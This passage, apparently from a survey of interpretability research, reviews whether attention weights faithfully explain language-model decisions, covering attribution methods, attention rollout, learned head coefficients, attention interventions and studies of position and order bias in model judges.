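The last two maps both hid the use of gender, but one was far more convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this difference between faithfulness and plausibility, which explains part of the dispute. Jain and Wallace asked whether attention is faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers define an explanation as a plausible account of a decision, which need not be faithful. Under that definition, several different maps could be acceptable, and only a study with people could show how good they are.

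Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone who wants a faithful ranking of input words should use attention. Input attribution methods, which they call saliency methods, are designed for this purpose. These methods usually account for the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Most also need only one or a few extra passes through the network.

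These methods measure different things. Suppose a model computes 3x₁ + x₂ with inputs x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the output is more sensitive to x₁. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 and 2, because only x₂ contributed to this output. Bastings and Filippova call the gradient sensitivity and the product saliency.

Bastings and Filippova do not claim that attribution solves the problem. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the model's confidence may drop for that reason alone. Some attribution methods are unreliable, and a list of scores for single words cannot show how words combine. They also limit their argument to developers who want to know which words mattered. Attention may still be useful for other purposes, such as helping people complete a task faster. Lopardo and colleagues later supported the preference for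 attribution over attention with a mathematical analysis of a classifier with one layer of attention.

Combining attention with gradients also helps find decisive words. In Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, deleting the word with the largest attention weight changed 8.4% of decisions with one type of attention and 5.4% with another. When each weight was multiplied by its gradient, deleting the top word changed 11.7% and 8.2%. Adding a learned score for each word, independent of its context, raised these figures to as much as 14.0% and 12.6%, but with the second type of attention it made attention weights without gradients slightly worse at finding decisive words.

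### Does the most attended word support the decision?

Attention weights have no sign, so the most attended word may count against the model's decision. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested how often this happens. They removed the input with the largest weight and measured the model's confidence in its original answer. Confidence should fall if the input supported the answer, so they counted a rise as a violation.

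Liu and colleagues found that raw attention produced violations in 30.9% of cases in models with recurrent or convolutional encoders and similar attention-based models, compared with 42.5% for random explanations. Multiplying the weights by their gradients reduced the rate to 6.9%. These averages include questions about images as well as text. They tested two transformers only on the image questions, and there the rate for raw attention was 45.4%, hardly better than the 46.8% for random explanations.

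The test somewhat disadvantages raw attention, which has no sign, but the missing sign explains only part of its violations. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 31%. Liu and colleagues reduced this to 16% by adding only the sign of the gradient, to 15% by adding only its size, and to 2% by adding both. The size can change which word ranks first, so the drop to 15% means that raw attention must sometimes have ranked the wrong word first.

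Tutek and Šnajder's formula suggests why the product works so well in these simple classifiers. If the hidden states are held fixed, the gradient of the score with respect to αᵢ is w · hᵢ. Multiplying it by αᵢ gives exactly what that state adds to the score, apart from the constant b. Raw attention leaves out w · hᵢ, just as a heat map leaves out the value vectors in a transformer. The product still describes hidden states rather than words, so it cannot separate the information from different words that the encoder has mixed together.

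### What the two camps agree on

The two sides disagree less than the titles of the two best-known papers suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention correlates weakly with other measures of importance in these models, and they confirm that adversarial weights exist for some tasks. They advise against treating attention as the one faithful account of how a model gets from input to output. On the other side, Serrano and Smith found that the largest weight usually matters more than a random one, and they call attention a noisy predictor of importance. Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

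Both camps also found that whether attention explains a decision depends on the model and the task. Attention is more informative when the encoder mixes less information between words and when a few words decide the answer. Researchers therefore can't assume that an attention heat map is faithful without testing the model that produced it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why language models use words they were told to avoid, starts from this position and describes attention weights as a routing signal rather than a direct indicator of what information a model uses.

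## Tests of attention as explanation in large language models

The classifiers in the 2019 debate had a single attention layer, while large language models have many. Some researchers have tried to correct attention weights for what they omit and to learn which heads' weights are reliable. Others have changed the weights and observed the effect on the model's answer.

### Weight and contribution

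Suppose a head gives an attention sink a weight of 0.80 and a content word a weight of 0.15. If the sink's value vector has length 0.05 and the word's has length 2.0, the sink adds a vector of length 0.04 to the output and the word adds one of length 0.30. The word contributes more than seven times as much as the sink, even though the sink looks about five times as important on a heat map of the attention weights.

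Kobayashi and colleagues call the use of this product norm-based analysis. The contribution of token j to the update of token i is

|αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)|

where f(xⱼ) is the value vector after the head's output matrix. In BERT, the correction matters much less for ordinary words than for the separator. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was only 22% of their mean, and for tokens other than punctuation and special markers, length had almost no correlation with weight (−0.06).

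Across BERT's vocabulary, rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words such as "the" mainly by shortening their vectors.

Kobayashi and colleagues also examined a system that translates German into English. In one example, the system had just written "a" and was about to write "student". Heads in the earlier layers attended to "ein", which corresponds to the word just written, and heads in the later layers attended to "Schüler", which corresponds to the next one. Averaging the attention weights over layers would blend these two relations.

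The length of a contribution can still mislead because it leaves out direction. If two words add (0.30, 0) and (−0.28, 0), each looks important, but together they add only 0.02, half as much as the sink adds. Norm-based analysis also covers one layer at a time, and a later layer may not use what an earlier one added.

### When a position no longer holds one token

In later layers, positions combine information from multiple tokens, so even a correct measure of a position's contribution there does not measure the contribution of its original token.

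Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, ran into this problem when they looked for heads that link a word to its category, such as "Labradoodle" to "dog". By the middle layers, a token's hidden state pointed in a substantially different direction from its original embedding. This change does not prove that tokens had mixed, because feed-forward networks also change a vector without bringing in other tokens. The attention maps still looked linguistically sensible after the token embeddings were shuffled, positions were swapped or noise was added to the scores. The shuffling result is a reason not to trust a map just because it looks grammatical.

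Attention rollout tries to trace the mixture back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested it on a six-layer transformer without a causal mask, which predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb has to agree with "key". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded how far the probability of the correct form changed. They then compared the resulting ranking of words with three rankings based on attention. These are the average rank correlations for 2,000 sentences:

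| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Rollout from the last layer predicts influence much better than the last layer's own weights. But the first layer's raw weights do almost as well as rollout over all six layers. One would expect this if mixing between tokens is the main problem, because the first layer is the only one where each position still holds a single token.

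Attention flow, the third method, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could pass from an input token to the output. If a route has weights of 0.5 and 0.2, rollout multiplies them to get 0.1, while flow takes the smaller weight, 0.2. Flow was somewhat better than rollout at predicting gradients (0.61 against 0.54 at the last layer), but it is much slower. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text requires four times as much computation for rollout and sixteen times as much for flow.

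These results come from a small model and one grammatical task. In a version of DistilBERT trained to classify sentiment, the correlations with gradients at the last layer were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, so none of the three was very useful. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) notes that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention, not with other ways of assigning relevance. The more recent *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) makes a more modest claim for rollout, treating it as a description of how attention could spread information, not as an exact account of how hidden states change.

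Abnar and Zuidema also warn that both methods will favour the first tokens in a model with a causal mask, and they recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can see. Herasimchyk and colleagues kept this bias because they wanted to predict average influence, which includes it. The correction makes more sense for explaining a single verdict, since a token that ranks high in every prompt does not help to explain that verdict. Herasimchyk and colleagues' corrected rollout for RoPE models also shows that one can combine rollout with measured contributions.

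Neither rollout nor norm-based analysis depends on the answer being explained. If a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.55 and answer B 0.45, the maps for "why A?" and "why B?" are identical. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* combines the attention maps with gradients and relevance scores for a chosen output, and removes negative contributions, to produce a separate map for each possible answer.

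### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, begin by observing that attention weights from some heads explain a model's output far better than those from others. They asked Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football report. One head in layer 19 attended to the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the distances of the kicker's three field goals, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words.

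Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient θ. The score of a source, which can be a word or a sentence, is

score = Σₕ θₕ aₕ

where aₕ is the total weight that head h gives the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Take two sentences, X and Y, and two heads, with invented numbers:

| | Coefficient | Weight on X | Weight on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Head 2 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
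| Average weight | | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| AT2 score | | 0.122 | 0.028 |

The average slightly favours Y, but AT2 clearly favours X, because the second head has proved the better guide.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 training examples. For each example, they removed a random half of the sources 32 times, by blocking all attention to them, and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. They then fitted the coefficients so that the scores predicted these changes. Training took about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

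The tests compared AT2 with plain averages of the attention weights, with gradients, and with a method that repeats source removals for each new example. They covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which answered questions about texts or summarised them, and a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose sources included its own earlier reasoning. One measure was the drop in the answer's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources. The other was the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing random sets of sources. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients. It came close to the method that repeats the removals for every example, even in Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the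 task itself.

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same idea to models that reason about images, with regions of the image as sources. These are their averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking over five kinds of task:

| Method | LDS | Drop after removing the top five | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
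| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random scores probably get 0.31 instead of 0 because they are all positive. When more regions remain in the image, the sum of their scores is higher and the model is more likely to give its original answer. Averaged attention scores are also positive, so they add only 0.09 to what counting the regions would achieve. The learned coefficients use the same attention maps and add 0.41.

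Attention weights thus contain a good deal of information about influence, but learning how to read them takes thousands of removal experiments on the same model. Even with the coefficients, a sum of separate scores cannot represent redundant sources. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both may change the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that a model choosing between "cat" and "dog" probably attends to words relevant to both, although it writes only one of them. The same would apply to a judge that assigns similar probabilities to two answers. The first-token sink plays almost no part in these tests, because only the words of the context or the model's own thoughts count as sources.

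### Attention against random explanations

An explanation that identifies important words should at least do better than a random selection of words. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether attention meets this standard in seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged attention over all layers and heads, kept the 20% of tokens with the most weight, and measured how much of the prediction remained.

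In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive, and an empty text gets 0.50. If only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, the score is 0.72, so these words retain

(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79%

of the signal. Basu and Chakraborty repeat the measurement with 50 random sets of the same size. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%, and a useless explanation should win about half the time.

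They removed the other tokens in two ways, by deleting them or by replacing them with tokens from other texts. The table gives the win rates of attention in percent, first with deletion and then with replacement:

| Model | Sentences from film reviews | Full film reviews | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
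| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

With deletion, attention does worse than chance in 4 of the 28 cases and gradients in 14. The average win rates are 64% for attention and 55% for gradients. Some of the results below 50% are probably due to chance, because the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty give for other cases extend two to six points either way. Others are real failures. In several film reviews, the gradient method picked the word "a" rather than adjectives such as "gorgeous", and its win rate was zero.

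So attention is not generally worse than gradients in these models, unlike in the recurrent classifiers. But the result for any one model can depend on the details of the test. On sentence pairs, attention's win rate for Llama 3.2 falls from 86% to 43% when tokens are replaced instead of deleted, while its win rate for Qwen stays at 77%. On film-review sentences, attention's win rate for GPT-2 ranged from 43% to 73% across five wordings of the prompt. With one of these wordings, GPT-2 classified only 52% of the sentences correctly, and it is not clear what an explanation of near-random answers should look like.

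Basu and Chakraborty also compared the highlighted words in sentence pairs with the words people had marked as important. In all three models they checked, the overlap was almost uncorrelated with the win rate (absolute correlation below 0.04). Maps that agreed better with human judgement were no more faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg had warned about this gap between human agreement and faithfulness.

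Comparing attention with random explanations can mislead when one keeps more of the text than the other. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined an earlier test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while attention kept about 17. Random scores got 0.132 for preserving the prediction, against 0.052 for attention, but their only advantage was that they kept more of the text.

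Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. They took attention from the last layer of a Llama model and a Mistral model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After this change, attention preserved the prediction better than random scores did on average over five datasets (0.49 versus 0.43 in one model, 0.46 versus 0.37 in the other). When they removed the highlighted words instead, attention had no clear advantage over random scores (0.77 versus 0.78, and 0.51 versus 0.50). The words with the most attention may therefore be enough to support an answer without being the only ones that could. Huang and Chan's own method, which multiplies attention by value vectors and gradients, had the best average in the removal test but not in the preservation test.

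### Raising attention to function words

All these tests measure how well unaltered attention weights predict something else. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya changed the weights. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation relay information across a sentence, so more attention to them might help a model use distant words. They added a bias of up to 2 to the attention score of each of these tokens, in all layers and heads.

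With the largest bias, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in Llama 3.2 1B. The effects on prediction were small or inconsistent:

- GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement at any distance.
- OPT-1.3B improved by 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got worse by 0.3 points at 40 to 90.
- Llama 3.2 3B got worse, by as much as 5 points.

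Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention largely describes a computation without controlling it. They name several limitations. They confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, but many of the null results are for much longer distances, where a sink could have absorbed the change. Each Llama result comes from two random seeds, and all the models were base models with fewer than 3.5 billion parameters. The greatest harm to Llama 3.2 3B occurred with a bias of 0.1, which multiplies a token's share of attention by at most about 1.1, so that harm may well be noise.

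The intervention was also mild. A bias of 2 could raise a single token's weight about sevenfold, but here the bias applied to many tokens, which split the gain among them. In OPT-1.3B, the average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131. A null result after such a small shift does not rule out an effect from a larger one. A uniform bias could also help in some heads and hurt in others.

In a contrasting test, Dangal and Shakya inserted commas between content words. At a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word by 0.007, while random content words lowered it by 0.029. They infer that function tokens are useful because of what their hidden states compute, not because of the attention they receive. But the random words were inserted in random places, and a misplaced noun would be expected to do more harm than a comma. The evidence from Llama 3.2 3B is better,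 because commas moved the target word up that model's ranking by thousands of places.

Dangal and Shakya's last argument compares two models. In a task with one correct name and three distractors, OPT-1.3B preferred the correct name 84% of the time at a distance of 80 tokens, and Llama 3.2 1B did so 58.5% of the time. Dangal and Shakya say this is the opposite of what one would expect from the models' attention. But the result seems to fit their own figures, in which attention falls more steeply with distance in the Llama model, which also did worse. Their stronger evidence is that both models became more accurate as the distance grew, while their attention declined. This is not conclusive either, because increasing the distance to the target also changed the spacing between the facts.

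### Balancing attention between two sources

In *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a choice that resembles the judge's, in which a model has to answer a question using two contradictory pieces of evidence, such as a paragraph and a table. They built 12,000 such pairs, randomised their order, and excluded questions that the model could answer from memory. When the formats differed, ten models mentioned both claims in only 3% to 24% of their answers. When they took one side, they tended to favour ordinary text. The models sided with the structured source in about 40% of one-sided answers when it was a table, and in 24% when the same facts were in an infobox, the summary panel of a Wikipedia article.

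For three of the models, Liu and colleagues compared the answers with the attention on each source. The more unequal the attention, the less often a model mentioned both claims (rank correlations of −0.31, −0.37 and −0.54). But when a model took one side, it chose the source with less attention 82% of the time, so inferring its preference from a heat map would usually have given the wrong answer. Perhaps much of the attention on tables and infoboxes went to their many brackets and separators, since punctuation can act as a sink, receiving attention but passing on little information.

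They then equalized the attention to the two sources while the model wrote its answer. If the sources had total weights of 0.06 and 0.02, for example, the intervention would scale both to 0.04 and leave all other weights unchanged. All three models mentioned both claims more often for every pair of formats. In the remaining answers, the models hardly changed which side they took, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With only six pairs of formats, the test could have missed a modest shift.

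Attention weights therefore had a causal effect on whether a source appeared in the answer, but little detectable effect on which source the answer favored. This may explain why Hsieh and colleagues clearly improved results by moving attention between documents. Their models had overlooked the right document, and more attention helped them find it. A judge that prefers the first answer after reading both has a different problem, because it has not overlooked the second. However, the format study did not vary attention to early and late sources, so it does not settle whether attention causes a preference for the first answer.

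### Why a head attends where it does

The tests so far take the attention weights as given. One can also ask why a head gives a token a high score, and the formula for the score makes a partial answer possible. The query and the key are linear functions of the two tokens' normalised hidden states. If one writes each state as a sum of recognisable parts, which interpretability researchers call features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. Here is an invented example for the football question:

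| Feature of the attending token | Paired with "is a number" | Paired with "starts a sentence" |
|---|---|---|
| "A number comes next" | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| "Follows a question" | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The score is 5.6, mostly because the model is about to write a number and the other token is a number. A different token could have the same score, and so the same weight, because it starts a sentence. The heat map would show equally dark cells for the two tokens, even though the head attended to them for unrelated reasons.

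Ran-Milo and colleagues explain the attention sink in GPT-2 in this way, using query biases and the first position's learned vector, although these components don't represent meanings. In a model that judges answers, the same approach could distinguish a head that attends to the first answer because of its position from one that attends to it because the answer contains an error.

Such an explanation is only as good as the features, and it leaves unexplained any part of the hidden state that they fail to capture. It also accounts only for the attention weight. Even if the features show why a head attends to a token, the vector it passes on may have no effect on later layers, so one would also have to trace the value vector's effect on the model's decision.

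## Experiments that separate attention from other causes of order effects

Swapping two answers changes several things inside a judge at once. Each answer can attend to different text, stands at a different distance from the verdict, may receive a different share of attention and has different hidden states. If the answer shown first is always labelled A, each answer also gets a new letter. To find out which of these changes altered the verdict, one has to vary one of them and keep the others as fixed as possible:

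| Candidate cause | Manipulation | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | Open or block attention between chosen groups of tokens | The hidden states of those tokens and everything computed from them |
| Positional encoding | Give tokens other position numbers, with the same text and mask | Attention weights, and through them later states |
| Size of attention weights | Overwrite the weights and keep the value vectors | States in later layers |
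| Content of the states attended to | Insert states from another run and keep the weights | States in later layers |
| Label preference | Vary the labels independently of position | How familiar the layout is |
| Training data | Retrain the same architecture with the evidence in other places | Everything the model has learned |

Label preferences are the easiest cause to test because the test requires no access to the model's internals. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model that selected images picked the first one in 51.8% of calls even when arbitrary two-character codes replaced the letters, compared with 27.8% if its choices had been spread evenly across positions. Testing the first four causes in the table requires intervening inside a trained model.

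### Separating weights from content

Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of a model with the state from another run, to see what that state causes. It can transfer attention weights alone or a head's whole output. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) compares the two. If α stands for a head's attention weights and V for its value vectors, the output in run 2 can take three forms:

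original = α₂V₂

pattern patch = α₁V₂

output patch = α₁V₁

Suppose the model has to look up C in run 1, where the text maps C to D. In run 2, it has to look up A, and the text maps A to B and C to E. Without a patch, run 2 answers B. A pattern patch, which inserts only run 1's attention weights, makes run 2 attend to its own record for C and answer E. An output patch, which inserts run 1's whole attention output, makes it answer D. Only the pattern patch isolates the effect of the weights, because the output patch also brings in content from run 1's text.

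In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) did find evidence that attention weights contribute to a bias, though the bias came from hints instead of order. They added hints such as "I think the answer is B" to exam questions. The hints affected Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B more after the final stage of reinforcement learning than before it. They then ran each version of a model with the other version's attention weights in six middle layers, leaving all other computation unchanged. This moved the hint's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. For example, if the hint raised the probability of B by 0.20 in one version and 0.30 in the other, a 70% shift would change the 0.20 to 0.27.

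They also swapped the weights in 20 random sets of six layers per model, leaving out the layers they had linked to the effect. Each of these swaps moved the effect by less than 30%. In Tulu, however, earlier random sets that included one of the linked layers had moved it 63% to 74%, so the six middle layers are not the only set that works.

### PINE: removing document order from the computation

Since order can enter only through the causal mask and the positional encoding, Wang and colleagues built a method, PINE (position-invariant inference), that makes both ignore the order of chosen parts of a prompt. These parts are called documents, and for a judge they are the two answers. PINE needs no retraining. It replaces the ordinary attention step in every layer and head with these steps:

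1. Tokens in each document may attend to all the other documents, in both directions. Within a document, the causal mask stays in place, so the words keep their order.
2. PINE calculates attention weights without any positional encoding. It adds up the weights that one document's tokens give to another document and divides the sum by the other document's length. The result is the other document's importance.
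3. When a document's tokens attend, PINE numbers the positions as if that document came last, with the most important of the others closest to it. For the text after the documents, it also puts the most important document closest.
4. The head then calculates attention with the new position numbers.

A document can have different position numbers depending on which token is attending to it, although the tokens do not move. Wang and colleagues give an example with one opening token and three documents of two tokens each. If document 2 is more important to document 1 than document 3 is, then document 1 attends as if document 3 were at positions 2 and 3, document 2 at 4 and 5, and itself at 6 and 7. With only two answers, each attends to the other as if the other came first.

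The proof that the output does not depend on document order goes layer by layer. In a model with RoPE, the vectors entering the first layer depend only on the tokens. Suppose the vectors entering some layer do not depend on document order. Then the importance scores do not depend on it either, because PINE calculates them without positions. The scores determine the new position numbers, so every token attends to the same vectors with the same rotations in any order. The layer's other steps do not depend on position, so its output does not depend on document order either, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

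The guarantee holds only if each answer keeps its label when it moves. Otherwise a preference for a letter could survive.

Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. These are percentages of correct verdicts on its reasoning questions. I calculated the column of averages from the two before it:

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Shuffled | PINE |
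|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Larger models tended to favour the first answer and smaller ones the second. Across the nine models tested, PINE beat the shuffled order by an average of 7.1 points. But shuffling puts the better answer first about half the time, so its score should be close to the average of the two fixed orders. In several models it is much lower, for no obvious reason. PINE's gain over the fixed-order average is about 3.5 points, and it almost disappears in Llama-3 8B.

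When Llama-3 70B answered questions from a list of documents, PINE scored 1.2 points higher than ordinary inference with 10 documents and 2.0 points lower with 20. Most of the benefit came from letting documents attend to each other. Leaving out the new position numbers lowered the score by only 0.3 points with 10 documents and 1.5 with 20, although the proof requires them. PINE took about twice as long as ordinary inference on judging tasks and eight times as long on questions with 20 documents.

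One of the comparison methods gives better evidence about causes than PINE does. It blocks all attention between the two answers but keeps their ordinary position numbers. The mask treats both answers alike, so any remaining order effect must come from the positional encoding. In Llama-3 8B, blocking changed a preference for the first answer into a preference for the second, with accuracy on the reasoning questions at 43.7% when the better answer came first and 66.7% when it came second. In Qwen1.5 7B, blocking strengthened the preference for the first answer. Accuracy fell from 62.1% to 60.7% when the better answer came first and from 54.3% to 44.1% when it came second.

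Wang and colleagues suggest that the causal mask generally favours distant content, while RoPE favours nearby content. Llama fits this description, but Qwen does not, because attention from its second answer to the first apparently helped the second. The mask can therefore bias a judge towards either answer, depending on how the model uses the information the mask lets through.

PINE confirms that order enters through the mask and the positions, since removing order from both removes its effect on the output. But it does not show that large weights on early tokens cause the bias, because it changes what each answer can attend to, the distances between tokens, the attention weights and the hidden states at the same time. It also leaves the opening tokens' keys and values unchanged, so an attention sink there can persist after the judge's order effect is gone.

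### Context before or after the options

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave reading questions with four options to 21 models with a causal mask and 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, placing the passage either before or after the question and options. On four sets of questions, average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, a gap of 14.7 points. Ok and Lee tested three explanations for the gap.

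Ok and Lee first tested whether training data causes the effect, since models may have seen more prompts with the passage first. They compared nine base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found almost the same accuracy gap between the two orders, 14.7 points against 14.1. Adding five solved examples with the passage last raised accuracy in that order by only 3.1 points. They conclude that the training distribution is not the main cause. But a base model and its instruction-tuned version share their pretraining, which may have contained many more passages followed by questions than the reverse. The comparison therefore makes instruction tuning an unlikely cause but doesn't rule out pretraining data.

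The second explanation was that models forget the options while reading the passage. But when asked to repeat the options, they did so correctly 94.7% of the time when the passage came last and 93.5% when it came first.

The third was the causal mask. If the options come before the passage, their hidden states cannot contain anything from it. The final token can still attend to both, but it has to match the passage to options that the model processed without the passage. Ok and Lee compared architectures to test this:

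| Architecture | Passage first | Passage last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 models with a causal mask | 69.3 | 54.5 | 14.7 |
| Flan-T5 XL, which reads the prompt in both directions | 77.4 | 76.0 | 1.4 |
| Dream 7B, a diffusion model with two-way attention | 77.6 | 78.0 | −0.4 |
| FalconMamba 7B, without softmax attention | 72.2 | 54.0 | 18.2 |

Ok and Lee also report no gap in BERT and similar encoders, but those models scored 21% to 24%, no better than guessing, so they could not have shown one. Flan-T5 and Dream are much better evidence because they can do the task, though their training also differs from that of the other models, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the mask. FalconMamba has no attention weights, yet its gap is larger than the transformers' average, so a model can have this order effect without attention.

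The other evidence comes from three interventions. In prompts with the passage first, Ok and Lee blocked attention from the options to the passage, and accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. In prompts with the passage last, they replaced the options' hidden states in the middle and later layers with states from the passage-first run, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Simply repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. The averages hide large differences between model families, which I calculated from the results for individual models:

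| Models | Gap between the orders | Loss from blocking | Gain from patching | Gain from repeating the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Llama models | 13.1 | 12.6 | −1.0 | 7.7 |
| 4 Gemma models | 14.4 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| 11 Qwen models | 15.8 | 40.1 | 9.2 | 7.4 |

If blocking only recreated the disadvantage of having the passage last, accuracy should fall by about as much as the gap. This is roughly what happened in the Llama and Gemma models. In the Qwen models the loss was far greater, so the intervention must have damaged something else. It may have removed the attention sink. Llama and Gemma prompts normally begin with a BOS token, which the options could still attend to. Qwen prompts normally do not, so if the blocked tokens included the first token of the prompt, the options would have lost their sink along with the passage.

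Patching did not help the Llama models, and it lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 5.6 points. States from one run may not fit well into another because the same option is at a different position in each. Repeating the options avoids this problem and helped all 21 models. But it also puts the options closer to the answer, so a good control would be to repeat them before the passage, where they still could not attend to it.

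The mask does not explain why the gap varied with the position of the right answer. The gap was 22.4 points when the right answer was option A and 9.9 when it was D, although none of the four options could attend to the passage. Ok and Lee point out that D is closest to the passage. The models may also have favoured the last option when they made little use of the passage.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap, from 11.8 points to 2.0 in Gemini 3 Flash. This is consistent with tokens written after the whole prompt being able to match the passage to the options.

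The experiments make a good case that the mask causes much of this order effect. The problem is that the options cannot attend to later text, not that early tokens receive too much weight. The blocking test kept the text in the same order, and cutting one connection was enough to reproduce the loss in two model families. When a model judges two answers, the first answer similarly cannot attend to the second. But we can't predict from this which answer will win, because reading the first answer could help the judge find faults in the second or see why the second is better.

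### Position information in hidden states

The causal mask can also affect attention weights indirectly, by leaving traces of position in the hidden states. *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) looked for such traces in Mistral-7B. The researchers gave the model a list of 50 pairs of random strings and asked for the partner of one string. In early layers, they stopped the requested pair from attending to the pairs before it, but let it keep attending to the first token. They then measured attention in layers 15 to 20, where they had changed neither the mask nor the position numbers.

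Attention to the requested pair rose wherever it stood in the list, and so did accuracy. A pair in the middle received almost as much attention as one at the beginning. Giving the pair the position numbers of the last pair helped less, and giving it those of the first pair lowered accuracy when the pair was near the end. Yu and colleagues conclude that hidden states carry position information from the mask into later layers. However, the blocking also kept information from earlier pairs out of the requested pair, which could make it easier to find for reasons unrelated to position.

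To find the position information, they averaged hidden states over 2,000 random strings and looked for coordinates, or channels, whose values rise or fall steadily along the text. Channel 213 in Mistral-7B is one example. In layers 15 to 20, subtracting 0.3 from this channel at a single pair raised the attention on that pair above the attention on the first pair, even when it was not the requested pair.

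Their method for reducing position bias multiplies one such channel by a factor below 1. It does so only when calculating the last token's attention scores, and it leaves the value vectors alone. In each layer where it applies, the intervention therefore changes how much the last token attends to each position without directly changing what those positions pass on. These are the percentages of correct answers with 140 pairs, by the place of the requested pair in the list:

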